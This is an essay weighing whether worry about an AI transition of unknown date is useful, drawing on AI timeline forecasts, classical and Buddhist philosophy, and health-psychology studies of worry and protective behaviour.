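# Whether it is useful to worry about an AI transition when no one knows its date

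## Worry, the AI transition and its unknown date

An AI transition is a period in which artificial intelligence changes civilisation as a whole, for instance by doubling the pace of technical progress or by making half of people unemployable. Some forecasters expect one within two years, others around the middle of the century, and many say it may never come. People disagree about how to respond to such a large change with no known date. One view is that anxiety cannot alter an outcome nobody can foresee, and that it is better to focus on adjusting to changes as they arrive. The other is that preparing early is useful even when the date is so uncertain.

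McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a June survey of 3,488 adults, for which Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the rise happened between the 2022 survey (38%) and the 2023 one (52%), and the national total has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, though, the share rose from 29% in 2022 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 64% to 71% in two years.

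These numbers measure worry less well than they seem to. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, but not how often they think about AI or whether they have a catastrophe in mind. Somebody irritated by a bank's chatbot therefore counts the same as somebody who loses sleep over AI.

The evidence about people who lie awake worrying is weaker. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, two therapists who treat anxiety, say that more of their clients are now anxious about AI, and they advise such people to focus on what they can control. CBS spoke to them in September 2026, the month in which the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI would be smart enough to kill everyone. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026), Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon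 Valley, gives a similar account and says she hears these fears even from clients outside the technology business. None of the three therapists gives figures. Much of the distress about AI also has little to do with a transition. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, says in an article by the news site Infobae (2026) that most of it concerns the present, and the article describes losing a job as the most widespread of these nearer fears.

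### Three questions in one

Worry is repeated, uneasy thinking about something bad that may happen. *The relationship between worry and attentional bias to threat cues* (Georgiades, Cusworth and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes it as a preoccupation with the effects of a possible future event, how likely it is, and what might make it more or less likely. Anxiety is the unpleasant feeling of facing an uncertain threat, with or without worried thoughts. Someone whose chest tightens at a headline is already anxious, even before they start thinking about it.

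Preparation means acting before the transition, either to improve how it goes or to reduce one's own losses, for example by saving six months' wages now. Adaptation means adjusting to changes as they arrive. A person can retrain after a layoff or change their spending or habits, and a society can change its defences and institutions.

"Is it useful to worry?" combines three questions: whether the feeling helps, whether thinking about the matter helps, and whether acting early helps. The answers can differ, even for one person. A bookkeeper of thirty-five, for example, may feel dread every evening and do nothing about it. She may spend one calm Saturday working out which clients could replace her with software, and what her household could live on if they did. Or she may set up a monthly transfer into savings and not think about AI again for a year. Householders similarly pay fire insurance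 premiums for decades without dreading a fire.

Arguments about worry often confuse these questions. Early action may be useful even if the feeling of worry achieves nothing, and the usefulness of early action does not give anyone a reason to feel worried. The questions are still partly connected, because people have to think to find out whether there is anything to do, and a bad feeling may prompt that thinking. Georgiades and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing emotional well-being (how a person feels) from situational well-being (whether the person achieves what they set out to do). They suggest that a worry can harm emotional well-being and still help situational well-being when the worrier can influence the danger.

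### How forecasters state a date

A timeline is a forecast of when the transition will come, so it has to define what counts as the transition. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), picks the point at which AI brings civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because plans made today mostly need to produce results before it, and any that mature later are likely to be badly disrupted. He grants that the threshold has no sharp edge. People can still be right to prepare before they reach it, even if they cannot say exactly when they cross it.

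A careful forecaster spreads her probability for the AI transition over many years instead of naming one, and leaves some for "never". The median is the year by which she thinks the chance has reached one half. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance has reached 10% to the year by which it has reached 90%, so she gives the transition a 20% chance of falling outside it. The resulting curve is lopsided, with a peak in the near years and a tail lasting decades, because the transition cannot come earlier than now but can come very late.

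Ord's own curve has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, or 2029 to about 2126. He puts the chance of arrival within the next five years at about one in five. He compares his curve with one by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early dates, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's curve peaked at 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval extended past 2050.

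No single year sums up Kokotajlo's view well. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave a 73% chance that the transition would not have happened by then. "2030" is a better summary, but most listeners will take it to mean something like 2029 to 2031 and overlook the chance that the transition comes next year or takes a generation. Ord divides the same distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that. A planner who bets on the most likely term will be wrong about two times in three, with a 28% chance that the transition comes earlier and a 37% chance that it comes later.

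Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in *AI 2027* in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months after publication, they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the misreading to cause more trouble when 2027 ends. He points out in *AI #194* (2026) that even when a forecast is well calibrated, the event comes after the median half the time, so a quiet year should reduce the forecaster's credibility but not destroy it. He advises readers to be ready for both a very strange 2027 and a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

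### The forecasts in late 2026

Large panels give much later dates than Kokotajlo. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, say 2047. The institute ran the survey in April and May 2026 and published the results in June.

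The question sets a high bar, which pushes those dates back. The system must be on sale, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, and must cost no more than five times as much as the human. The dates also assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Panelists gave this a median probability of 80%. Multiplying by that probability gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers, but they show that the panel's unconditional midpoint is after 2050.

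When the same experts were asked how AI will rank among technologies by 2040, they gave on average a 24% chance to an impact like that of agriculture and another 11% to one like the rise of humans. Together, these put the chance of civilisational change by 2040 at about a third, higher than the chance they give to AGI, by the institute's definition, at nearly the same date. An AI transition could therefore come before a machine can beat good professionals at everything.

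The newest forecast is far earlier than any of these. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Kokotajlo, one of the co-authors, had earlier given that milestone a 27% chance by 2028, so the curve that Ord reproduces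 is out of date. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The team also concedes that its modelling was rushed and may contain errors, but doubts that they would overturn the conclusion.

Less than three months before the new forecast, by Lifland and colleagues' own account, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. They suspect that the model was missing something but could not determine what. That is a good reason to drop the old dates and some reason to be cautious about the new ones. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the update goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if development continues unchecked.

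The panel's record, however, suggests that the institute's date of 2050 should probably be somewhat earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had himself predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but by September it had solved 94%. How much earlier the date should be is hard to say, because these errors concern benchmarks and revenue, while a transition consists of effects on employment and economic output. Most forecasters expected little visible effect on either by now, and Todd notes that they have been right.

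Forecasts of the date have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, follows forecasters who update their dates in public. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier. In 2025 nearly all who changed their dates moved them later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who made a change moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

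### A die, an insurance table and an AI timeline

In ordinary risk, the outcome is unknown but informed people agree on the probabilities. Nobody knows how a die will land, but everybody who has examined it agrees that each face has one chance in six. A life insurer cannot say when a given customer will die, but two actuaries working from records of many people of the same age will produce nearly the same mortality table. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model that would yield them.

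AI timelines are deeply uncertain because there are no earlier AI transitions to count. Forecasters extrapolate instead, and they have to choose what to extrapolate. Lifland and colleagues tried the quality of AI's research judgement, the productivity gains that staff report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and their methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Those dates come from one team that shares most of its assumptions, and the spread between teams is far wider. The probability of arrival by about 2038 is more than 75% on Kokotajlo's older curve, 50% on Ord's and roughly 20% on the expert panel's. Part of that gap exists because the forecasters have not agreed on how to define the event.

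Ord says a probability curve like Kokotajlo's contains more information than "no idea when it will happen", though he finds that phrase a much better summary of it than "4 years". He thinks the lasting disagreement is itself evidence against a narrow range of dates, because anyone who holds to one must assume that equally well-informed people have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. He concludes that people have to act with the whole range in mind, since the date is unlikely to become clear in time. For a working estimate, he thinks it is reasonable to combine the curves of experts who disagree. Equal weights on the three figures for 2038 give about one chance in two, while a reader who trusts the panel most will get a figure closer to one in five. An actuary could check weights like these against past cases, but there are none for an AI transition.

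## The argument that worry cannot change the outcome

The case against worrying about AI comes in a weak form and a strong one. In its weak form it holds that worry never changed anything. That is false, because frightened people save money, change careers and join campaigns. The strong form admits as much, but holds that nothing an ordinary person does will make a difference to a danger so large and so hard to foresee. It has four premises and a conclusion:

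1. Worry is unpleasant, and it takes time and attention from the rest of life.
2. It repays this cost only if it makes something better than it would otherwise have been.
3. No ordinary person's worry affects whether the AI transition comes, when it comes or how well it goes.
4. Since nobody knows the date or the form of the transition, a person cannot learn from worrying how to protect herself either.
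5. So she does better to drop the worry, attend to what she controls and deal with the changes as they arrive.

The therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews gave nearly the same advice on CBS News. Justin Matthews says that people full of catastrophic what-ifs lose touch with their values and are no longer present with their friends and family. Jenny Matthews tells people to put their time and energy into what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information in front of us". She thinks it is reasonable to be concerned, but asks at what point the concern begins to consume someone's days.

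This is probably good advice for a client who already thinks about AI all day. Whether it is a good rule for everybody depends on when the undeniable information comes. People in a flood plain get undeniable information about a flood when water enters their homes, which is too late to buy insurance. Ord, as the forecasts showed, doubts that the date of the transition will become clear in time.

### What worry costs and what rehearsal gains

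Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who held pleasure to be the highest good, thought it was a waste to dwell on future evils. According to Cicero's *Tusculan Disputations*, he argued that foreseeing a misfortune does not make it any lighter, and that it is disagreeable enough when it comes. Someone who keeps thinking about what may happen to him is miserable the whole time, and if it never happens, he has been miserable for nothing. Epicurus advised turning one's thoughts from the evil to past or hoped-for pleasures.

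An unknown date makes this objection stronger. Half an hour of dreading AI every evening adds up to about 180 hours a year. By 2038, Ord's median year, the total would be about 2,200 hours, and the transition may still be decades away.

Unlike Epicurus, the Cyrenaics, an older school that also prized pleasure, advised people to rehearse misfortunes. They thought that grief comes from misfortunes people did not expect. Cicero illustrates this with a speech from Euripides, in which Theseus dwells on exile and early death so that they will trouble him less when they come, and with the philosopher Anaxagoras, who said on hearing of his son's death that he had known his son was mortal. Cicero sides with the Cyrenaics, because he thinks that people who have long reflected on what can happen to anyone are less shaken when it happens, bear it as part of being human, and do not blame themselves for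 what they could not have avoided. He also thinks Epicurus's cure is impossible, because nobody can choose to forget an evil that weighs on them.

If Cicero is right, worry could be useful without changing the event at all. The second premise therefore has to allow that a worry is worth having if it improves the event, the person's position when it comes, or her ability to bear it. But Cicero also gives a reason not to expect too much from rehearsal. He believes that such evils lie more in opinion than in nature, and he grants that if they were real, foreseeing them could not make them lighter. A bookkeeper who has rehearsed losing her clients to software is less shocked when it happens than one who has not, but she loses as much income and owes the same rent.

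Cicero also recommends something quite different from worry. He means steady reflection on human life in general, including sickness, exile and bereavement, rather than a nightly return to one danger. His evidence is verses and anecdotes, so experiments on worry are a better guide to whether going over a fear eases it.

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, C. S. Lewis (1948) told readers afraid of the atomic bomb to live as they would have lived in a century of plague, or as they were already living in an age of cancer and motor accidents. He said that even before the bomb was invented, everyone they loved was certain to die, and many of them unpleasantly. If the bomb came, people should be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep". Someone has since reposted the essay for people who are worried about AI.

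Lewis considered the objection that the bomb might end civilisation as well as individual lives. He answered that, according to physics, all life will end anyway, so the bomb could only bring that end forward. A reader of the repost objects that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner matters considerably. Lewis partly concedes this when he writes that nobody on a ship that will certainly sink one day would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now.

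Lewis does not consider whether anyone can reduce the danger. People reduce many of the dangers on his own list. They wear seat belts, and during the war they built air-raid shelters, after which they could get on with their lives. Lewis gives good reasons not to let a danger take over one's mind, but he gives no reason to stop trying to reduce it.

### Fate and the doctor

The third premise, that an ordinary person's worry has no effect on the transition, draws on an ancient distinction between what is and isn't within our power. In *The Handbook*, the Stoic Epictetus puts opinion, aim, desire and aversion within our power, and body, property, reputation and office beyond it. The Stoics taught people to want only what depends on themselves. Epictetus advises readers to ask, whenever something looks bad, whether it is within their power, and if it isn't, to be prepared to say that "it is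 nothing to you".

Modern advice to focus on what you can control resembles Epictetus's, but most people today would count their savings and training as things they control, while Epictetus says property is outside our control. His view still allows for preparation, because he counts "whatever are our own acts" (in George Long's translation) as within our power. The bookkeeper's monthly transfer into savings is her own act, even though she cannot control what inflation does to the money. Epictetus would warn her not to let her peace of mind depend on the balance, but he gives her no reason to stop making the transfer.

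His division has only two sides, but people influence many things they do not control, including their health, their jobs and their country's laws. The third premise seems more obvious than it is if one takes "I do not control this" to mean "nothing I do affects it".

Ancient philosophers called a similar inference the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor will make no difference. One of these must be your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero notes that the argument can be made without mentioning fate, starting only from the claim that the sentence "You will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity.

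Chrysippus, who led the Stoics in the third century BC and believed in fate, replied that some facts hold whatever else happens, while others depend on further facts. He thought that if Socrates is going to die on a certain day, nothing Socrates does will change the date. But Laius cannot have a son without sleeping with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Recovery may depend on treatment in the same way, in which case the doctor's visit is fated along with the recovery. Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, rejected this reply. He argued that if earlier causes bring about everything, nothing is in our power, and since something clearly is, fate cannot govern everything. Although they disagreed about fate, neither gave a patient a reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

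People often say that worrying about AI is needless if it goes well and useless if it goes badly. As a reason for doing nothing, this is the idle argument again, because it assumes that AI will go well or badly regardless of what anybody does in the meantime. Strad, a recent graduate in the technology business who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied similar reasoning to learning skills. Strad looked for skills that would still be worth having alongside advanced AI, but saw no point in learning any of them because AI would eventually be able to do them all. But that might take twenty years, and Strad could earn a wage from the skill until then. Strad came to see this, and now finds it easier to look for skills because AI cannot yet do everything.

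The comparison with the idle argument fails in two ways, and both favour the critic of worry. First, a doctor treats the illness but lying awake does not, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should lie awake, whether or not they will recover. Second, the third premise can rest on an ordinary estimate of how much one person can do, rather than on fate or logic, and for some facts that estimate is close to zero. For the bookkeeper, the date of the AI transition is much like the day of Socrates' death in Chrysippus's example.

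### What one person could change

A person might try to change whether and when the transition comes, how well it goes, or how exposed she is to it. Whether she can do anything depends on which of these she is trying to change.

The head of an AI company has some influence over the date, because he can train a larger model this year or hold it back, but a bookkeeper has practically none. How well the transition goes also depends on what people do. CBS News quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build AI in the right way and very high if they build it in the wrong way. Amodei has a commercial interest in saying that AI can be built with little risk. Still, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from his company in protest, also blames the danger on developers' choices when he accuses them of "gambling with our lives".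 A bookkeeper can influence those choices, but only very slightly.

She has far more control over her exposure. Within the limits of her income, she decides whether to keep several months' wages in the bank and whether to depend entirely on work that software is becoming able to do. Savings can support her through unemployment, but neither measure helps in a future she doesn't survive, such as one where humans go extinct.

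An example with invented numbers shows how much a tiny share can be worth. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires outside tests of the most powerful AI systems, and the law would lower the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. The bookkeeper spends three hours writing a letter to her representative, which raises the chance that the law passes by one in ten million.

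The letter lowers her own risk of death by only one in ten billion, which would hardly justify the postage. But it lowers the risk by the same amount for some eight billion people. A tenth of a percentage point of eight billion is 8 million, so the law saves 8 million lives on average, and one ten-millionth of that is 0.8 of a life. If the letter has only a hundredth of the effect supposed here, it still saves 0.008 of a life, or one life for every 125 letters and 375 hours of work. Even a small share in a collective outcome can therefore be worthwhile. Her dread adds nothing to this total, because the letter has no more effect if she worries for ten years before writing it than if she writes it calmly.

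Many people distrust this kind of multiplication, with some reason. A stranger might promise to save a million billion lives if the bookkeeper gives him her savings. If she thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, multiplying as before gives 1,000 lives, more than a thousand times what the letter achieves, yet hardly anyone thinks she should pay. Philosophers call a rule that would require her to pay "fanatical" because it lets tiny chances of enormous benefits override everything else. One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold.

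A threshold for ignoring small effects rules out the stranger's promise, but it gives the wrong answer about letters. If ten million people each treat a one-in-ten-million effect as zero, nobody writes, although together they could have gotten the law passed. Each person's share is tiny, but the whole campaign would lower a risk to everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. A person can judge whether that reduction is worth having and, if it is, do her part. She can't judge the stranger's promise this way because it isn't part of a larger effort.

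The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can check against past cases. If the law drove development to more careless companies, the same calculation would give 0.8 of a life lost instead of 0.8 saved. Spending three hours on the basis of such an estimate is reasonable if she has some grounds for thinking the law would help. The estimate is a poor basis for giving up her job, and it gives her no reason to lose sleep.

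### When nobody knows whether there is a remedy

Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk, argued that there is no reason to be dejected about something that can be put right, and that dejection does not help if it can't be. The Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 6.10* presents his verse with several Tibetan commentaries. In one of them, Minyak Kunzang Sönam explains that dejection matters because it gives rise to anger, which destroys the good a person has built up.

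This argument does not advise inaction. Sazang Mati, a commentator born in 1294, tells the reader to discard unhappiness and work at the repair. Gyaltsap Je, writing somewhat later, adds that the unhappiness goes away once one acts. Kunzang Palden gives a broken cup as an example of something nobody can repair, and Minyak Kunzang Sönam says that such a situation has already passed.

Unlike a broken cup, an AI transition has not happened yet, and no one knows which of its harms people could still prevent. The verse leaves out the worrier's usual case, in which she cannot yet tell whether there is a remedy. It is then sensible to look for one. Suppose the bookkeeper spends eight hours on a Saturday examining her position, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that this leads to a measure that later spares her three months without work. Three months is about 500 working hours, so the day takes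 8 hours and saves 50 on average. If she finds nothing, she has some reason to treat that part of the problem as a broken cup and stop thinking about it.

Shantideva could accept all this and still object to the distress. If the bookkeeper can find out how to protect herself, she should do so cheerfully, and if she cannot, gloom will not help. His point about dejection therefore still holds under uncertainty, but it does not support the fourth premise, that people who do not know the date or form of the transition cannot learn how to protect themselves. The economist Tyler Cowen comes closer to defending that premise when he argues that nobody can foresee where radical technological change will lead. Even so, the bookkeeper needs little foresight to see that three months' savings would help if her largest client left for any reason.

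The philosopher Charlie Kurth thinks unease often leads people to act when they otherwise might not. In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), he describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a possible threat or difficulty whose outcome is unclear. On his account, an automatic system shaped by experience and culture detects the uncertainty and produces both the unpleasant feeling and an urge to be cautious and gather information. He uses "practical anxiety" for the kind people feel before a hard choice, when they can't tell from past experience what to do.

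One of Kurth's examples is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who has performed more than 400 brain operations. Marsh stops removing a tumour when he feels himself growing more anxious, and he regards that feeling as experience. Another example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but was so uneasy that he told both buyer and seller that slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity. Kurth believes the unease helped Woolman see that he might be doing wrong and made him think again. Kurth also values such anxiety for its own sake, because it shows that a person takes a grave decision seriously.

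If Kurth is right, worry can be worthwhile because it prompts a person to find out something useful. Critics doubt this, and Kurth himself cites a review by Zeidner and Matthews, which concluded that anxiety mostly harms performance when people are being judged. He also acknowledges a long tradition, from Confucius to Kant, in which a good person has a tranquil mind and does not need to be upset in order to think. In *Moral Anxiety*, Kurth (2022) answers sceptics who question whether moral anxiety really exists as an emotion, using a model based on Kant's account of conscience. A sceptic could still say that Woolman spoke up because he believed slavery was wrong, and that his unease was only a by-product. But Kurth has persuaded some specialists. In *Charlie Kurth, The Anxious Mind*, a review of the book, Kelly (2021) found his case largely convincing.

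Even if we accept Kurth's examples, they differ from worry about AI in important ways. Woolman had a document in front of him, and Marsh has a patient on the table. Their unease concerned a decision they had to make within minutes, and it could end once they had made it. Marsh can also learn from hundreds of earlier operations when his anxiety is worth heeding. Nobody has lived through an AI transition, so nobody has been able to learn this about their anxiety over one. If their dread grows from one day to the next, the change probably reflects the day's headlines more than the danger.

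Justin Matthews thinks people should leave the subject of AI alone when fear drives them to it, and research it freely when they are curious. This conflicts with Kurth's view that an uneasy person often has a question to answer. The disagreement is smaller in practice. Someone who reads about AI for the fifth time in an evening, without a question that the reading could settle, is not doing the kind of inquiry Kurth defends. But if her unease makes her ask which of her clients could replace her, and she then finds out, it has done her some good. On Shantideva's view she could and should have asked calmly, but many people do not ask until something bothers them.

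The argument is therefore right about distress that leads to no action, no useful knowledge and no greater ability to bear what comes. Such distress is unpleasant and brings no benefit, and an unknown date only prolongs it. But the conclusion also includes the advice to deal with changes as they arrive, which the four premises do not support, because they concern worry and a person can prepare without worrying. That advice would need another premise, that people lose nothing by waiting, which is false of anything that takes years to build up. The argument applies to the bookkeeper if she dreads AI every evening and does nothing about it, but not if she sets up the monthly transfer and forgets about AI for a year.

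## What worry does to action, attention and health

Kurth's examples show that unease made one surgeon pause and one Quaker speak up. Finding out whether worry usually leads people to act, and how it harms them, requires measuring it in many people. Most researchers who have done this studied illness, where they can ask people how worried they are and check later whether they got tested. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, meaning the researchers recorded who worried and who acted but did not randomly assign people to worry. Worried and calm people also differ in other ways. For example, a woman whose mother had breast cancer may worry more and also have a doctor who keeps telling her to get tested.

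Researchers usually express the link between worry and action as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that knowing how much a person worries doesn't help predict what she does, while an r of 1 means that each predicts the other exactly.

### How worry might lead to action

In *Worry*, written for the US National Cancer Institute, McCaul and Goetz (2020) suggest several ways worry could lead people to protect themselves. It may give a person another reason to act. Worried thoughts also recur unprompted, so they can remind her of something she would otherwise have forgotten. They may lead her to make a specific plan, or to picture the danger and ways of coping with it. A bookkeeper who keeps remembering that her largest client is trying out accounting software is less likely to put off asking about it.

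People also act to get rid of the feeling. The psychologist Howard Leventhal thought that a health threat gives people two problems, the illness and the emotion, and that they choose what to do partly by whether it will make them feel better. A clear scan brings relief, but so does switching off a programme about cancer. Kim Witte, who extended Leventhal's theory, thought it matters more whether people believe they can take the protective step. If they don't, they stay afraid and try to reduce the fear instead of the danger.

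In another well-known theory of how people respond to health warnings, Ronald Rogers gave fear no causal role. He thought people protect themselves because they believe that a danger is serious and that they are exposed to it, and that fear merely accompanies these beliefs. If he is right, a calm person with the same beliefs would do just as much. But McCaul and Goetz point out that worry and perceived risk correlate at only about 0.30, and that each may contribute separately to what people do. Worry is therefore distinct from believing in a danger, though this does not prove that it causes anything.

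Some of what people call worry is an attempt to solve a problem. McCaul and Goetz describe a study in which students wrote down their worrisome thoughts as they occurred. Raters classed well over half as problem solving, such as working out how to break up with someone or settle a dispute with a friend. In the rest, the students expected bad outcomes, repeated the same thoughts or blamed themselves. Most of these problems were small and immediate, so a student could usually do something about them within days, which is much harder with an AI transition.

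### Cancer tests and sunscreen

In *Does worry about breast cancer predict screening behaviors?*, Hay, McCaul and Magnan (2006) combined twelve studies with a total of 3,342 women. Each study measured worry about breast cancer first, then recorded whether the women examined their breasts or had a mammogram. More worried women were more likely to do so, but the link was reliable rather than strong, with a correlation of only 0.12. If half of the women were worried and half of all the women were screened, this correlation would mean that 56% of the worried women and 44% of the others were screened. Because the studies measured worry first, the later screening cannot have caused it, but a third factor, such as family history, could explain both.

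Worry about cancer in general predicts bowel testing even less well. *Cancer worry frequency vs. intensity and self-reported colorectal cancer screening uptake* (Vrinten, Stoffel and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 2,878 English adults aged 60 to 70, who were asked whether they had ever returned a home test kit. Background factors such as age, sex and social grade accounted for 5.8% of the variation in their answers. Adding how anxious people felt when they thought about cancer raised this to 6.8%, while adding how often they worried raised it only to 5.9%. The survey compared past tests with present worry, so it cannot show which came first.

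Vrinten and some of the same colleagues had earlier followed people invited to another bowel examination. Those who agreed that they worried a lot about cancer were more likely to say they would attend, but no more likely to turn up. Those who felt uncomfortable thinking about cancer were less likely to turn up. Vrinten and colleagues also cite a study of women who were not planning to have a mammogram. These women tended to say that they were not at all worried about breast cancer, and that they were so afraid of cancer that they did not want to know if they had it. Fear can therefore make people avoid a subject, and they will appear calm in a survey that measures only how often they think about it.

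*When We Should Worry More* (Notebaert, Chrystal and colleagues, 2014), an Australian experiment, looked more closely at which worries go with action. Forty students completed a hundred very short stories by filling in the last word. In one group the stories ended well, with a brown mark on the face turning out to be "attractive", and in the other they ended badly, with the mark "malignant". All the students then watched a 30-second campaign film in which melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, spreads through a sunbather's body. Finally, they imagined that an airline had lost their luggage on a beach holiday and given them a voucher for 200 Australian dollars, which they could spend on sun protection, such as hats and sunscreen, or on things like beach balls.

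The researchers analysed data from 39 students. The more a student's worry about melanoma rose during the film, the larger the share of the voucher they spent on sun protection (r = 0.42). General worry about money, work and relationships had almost no link with spending. Students with more of this general worry tended to have weaker intentions to use sun protection the following summer (r = −0.34), but this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers had lost seven students' answers about their intentions.

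The researchers randomly assigned the stories, not the worry, so the correlation of 0.42 is not an experimental result. Students who had read the cheerful stories became more worried during the film than those who had read the grim ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and the two groups spent about the same on sun protection. The voucher was imaginary, but preliminary results from a later group linked spending in the game at the start of summer with the sun protection people reported at the end of it (r = 0.37). The study therefore modestly supports the idea that protecting oneself against a particular danger is associated with worrying about that danger, but not with being a worrier in general.

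McCaul and Goetz find that protective action more often rises steadily with worry than rises and then falls. Some psychologists think that worry helps up to a point and then gets in the way, but McCaul and Goetz complain that nobody has said how much worry is too much. *Cancer Worry Distribution and Willingness to Undergo Colonoscopy*, a Swedish survey, likewise found that more worried people were more willing to have the examination, with no sign of a downturn. But the women in Hay and colleagues' twelve studies scored on average in the lowest third of the worry scales, and very high worry was uncommon. A pattern found among mildly worried people is weak evidence about people who lie awake worrying every night.

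Researchers found much stronger links between worry and action during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bazzoli, Probst and Lee (2021) surveyed 419 American workers three times for *Economic Stressors, COVID-19 Attitudes, Worry, and Behaviors among U.S. Working Adults*. Worry in June 2020 correlated at 0.56 with how closely people said they followed official precautions in August. Bronfman, Repetto and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,136 Chilean students for *Government Trust and Motivational Factors on Health Protective Behaviors to Prevent COVID-19*. Worry and fear predicted precautions better than trust in the government or the opinions of family and friends did. The students were far more afraid of infecting someone they loved than of catching the virus themselves.

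These correlations are probably larger partly because people reported both their own worry and their own behaviour, and someone who thinks of herself as careful may overstate both. The virus was also nearby, and a worried person could put on a mask right away. In the American study, people's attitudes to the precautions predicted their behaviour even better than worry did (r = 0.69).

Bazzoli and colleagues found that worry predicted precautions best among workers who had neither secure jobs nor enough money. Among secure workers, attitudes were the better predictor. The researchers had expected worry to lead to more precautions among secure workers, who had the means to act on it. Insecure workers still cannot afford every precaution. Washing one's hands costs almost nothing, but a worker who cannot pay this month's bills cannot save six months' wages, however worried she is.

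### What frightening messages add

Researchers cannot easily make people worry for a year, but they can randomly show one group a more frightening message than another. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 articles on such messages, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. The average effect on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person shown the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

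Fear-based messages worked better when they described a serious danger the audience faced and told people that they could take a recommended step or that the step would work. They also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) adds that the studies compared groups who saw more or less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with unfrightened ones. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, recommended against relying on fear alone because training people in the skills they need will probably work better in most situations.

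According to the University of Waterloo course page *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies found that threat had an effect only when people felt very able to act, and that feeling able to act had an effect only when the threat was high. The later, much larger analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that a frightening message works better when it includes an effective step, but can still have an effect without one. Both analyses support telling people what to do along with what to fear.

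These experiments measure what people think and intend more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear improved many outcomes, including attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour gave people a flipchart about tetanus vaccination, with or without a frightening appeal, and found no difference in how many were vaccinated.

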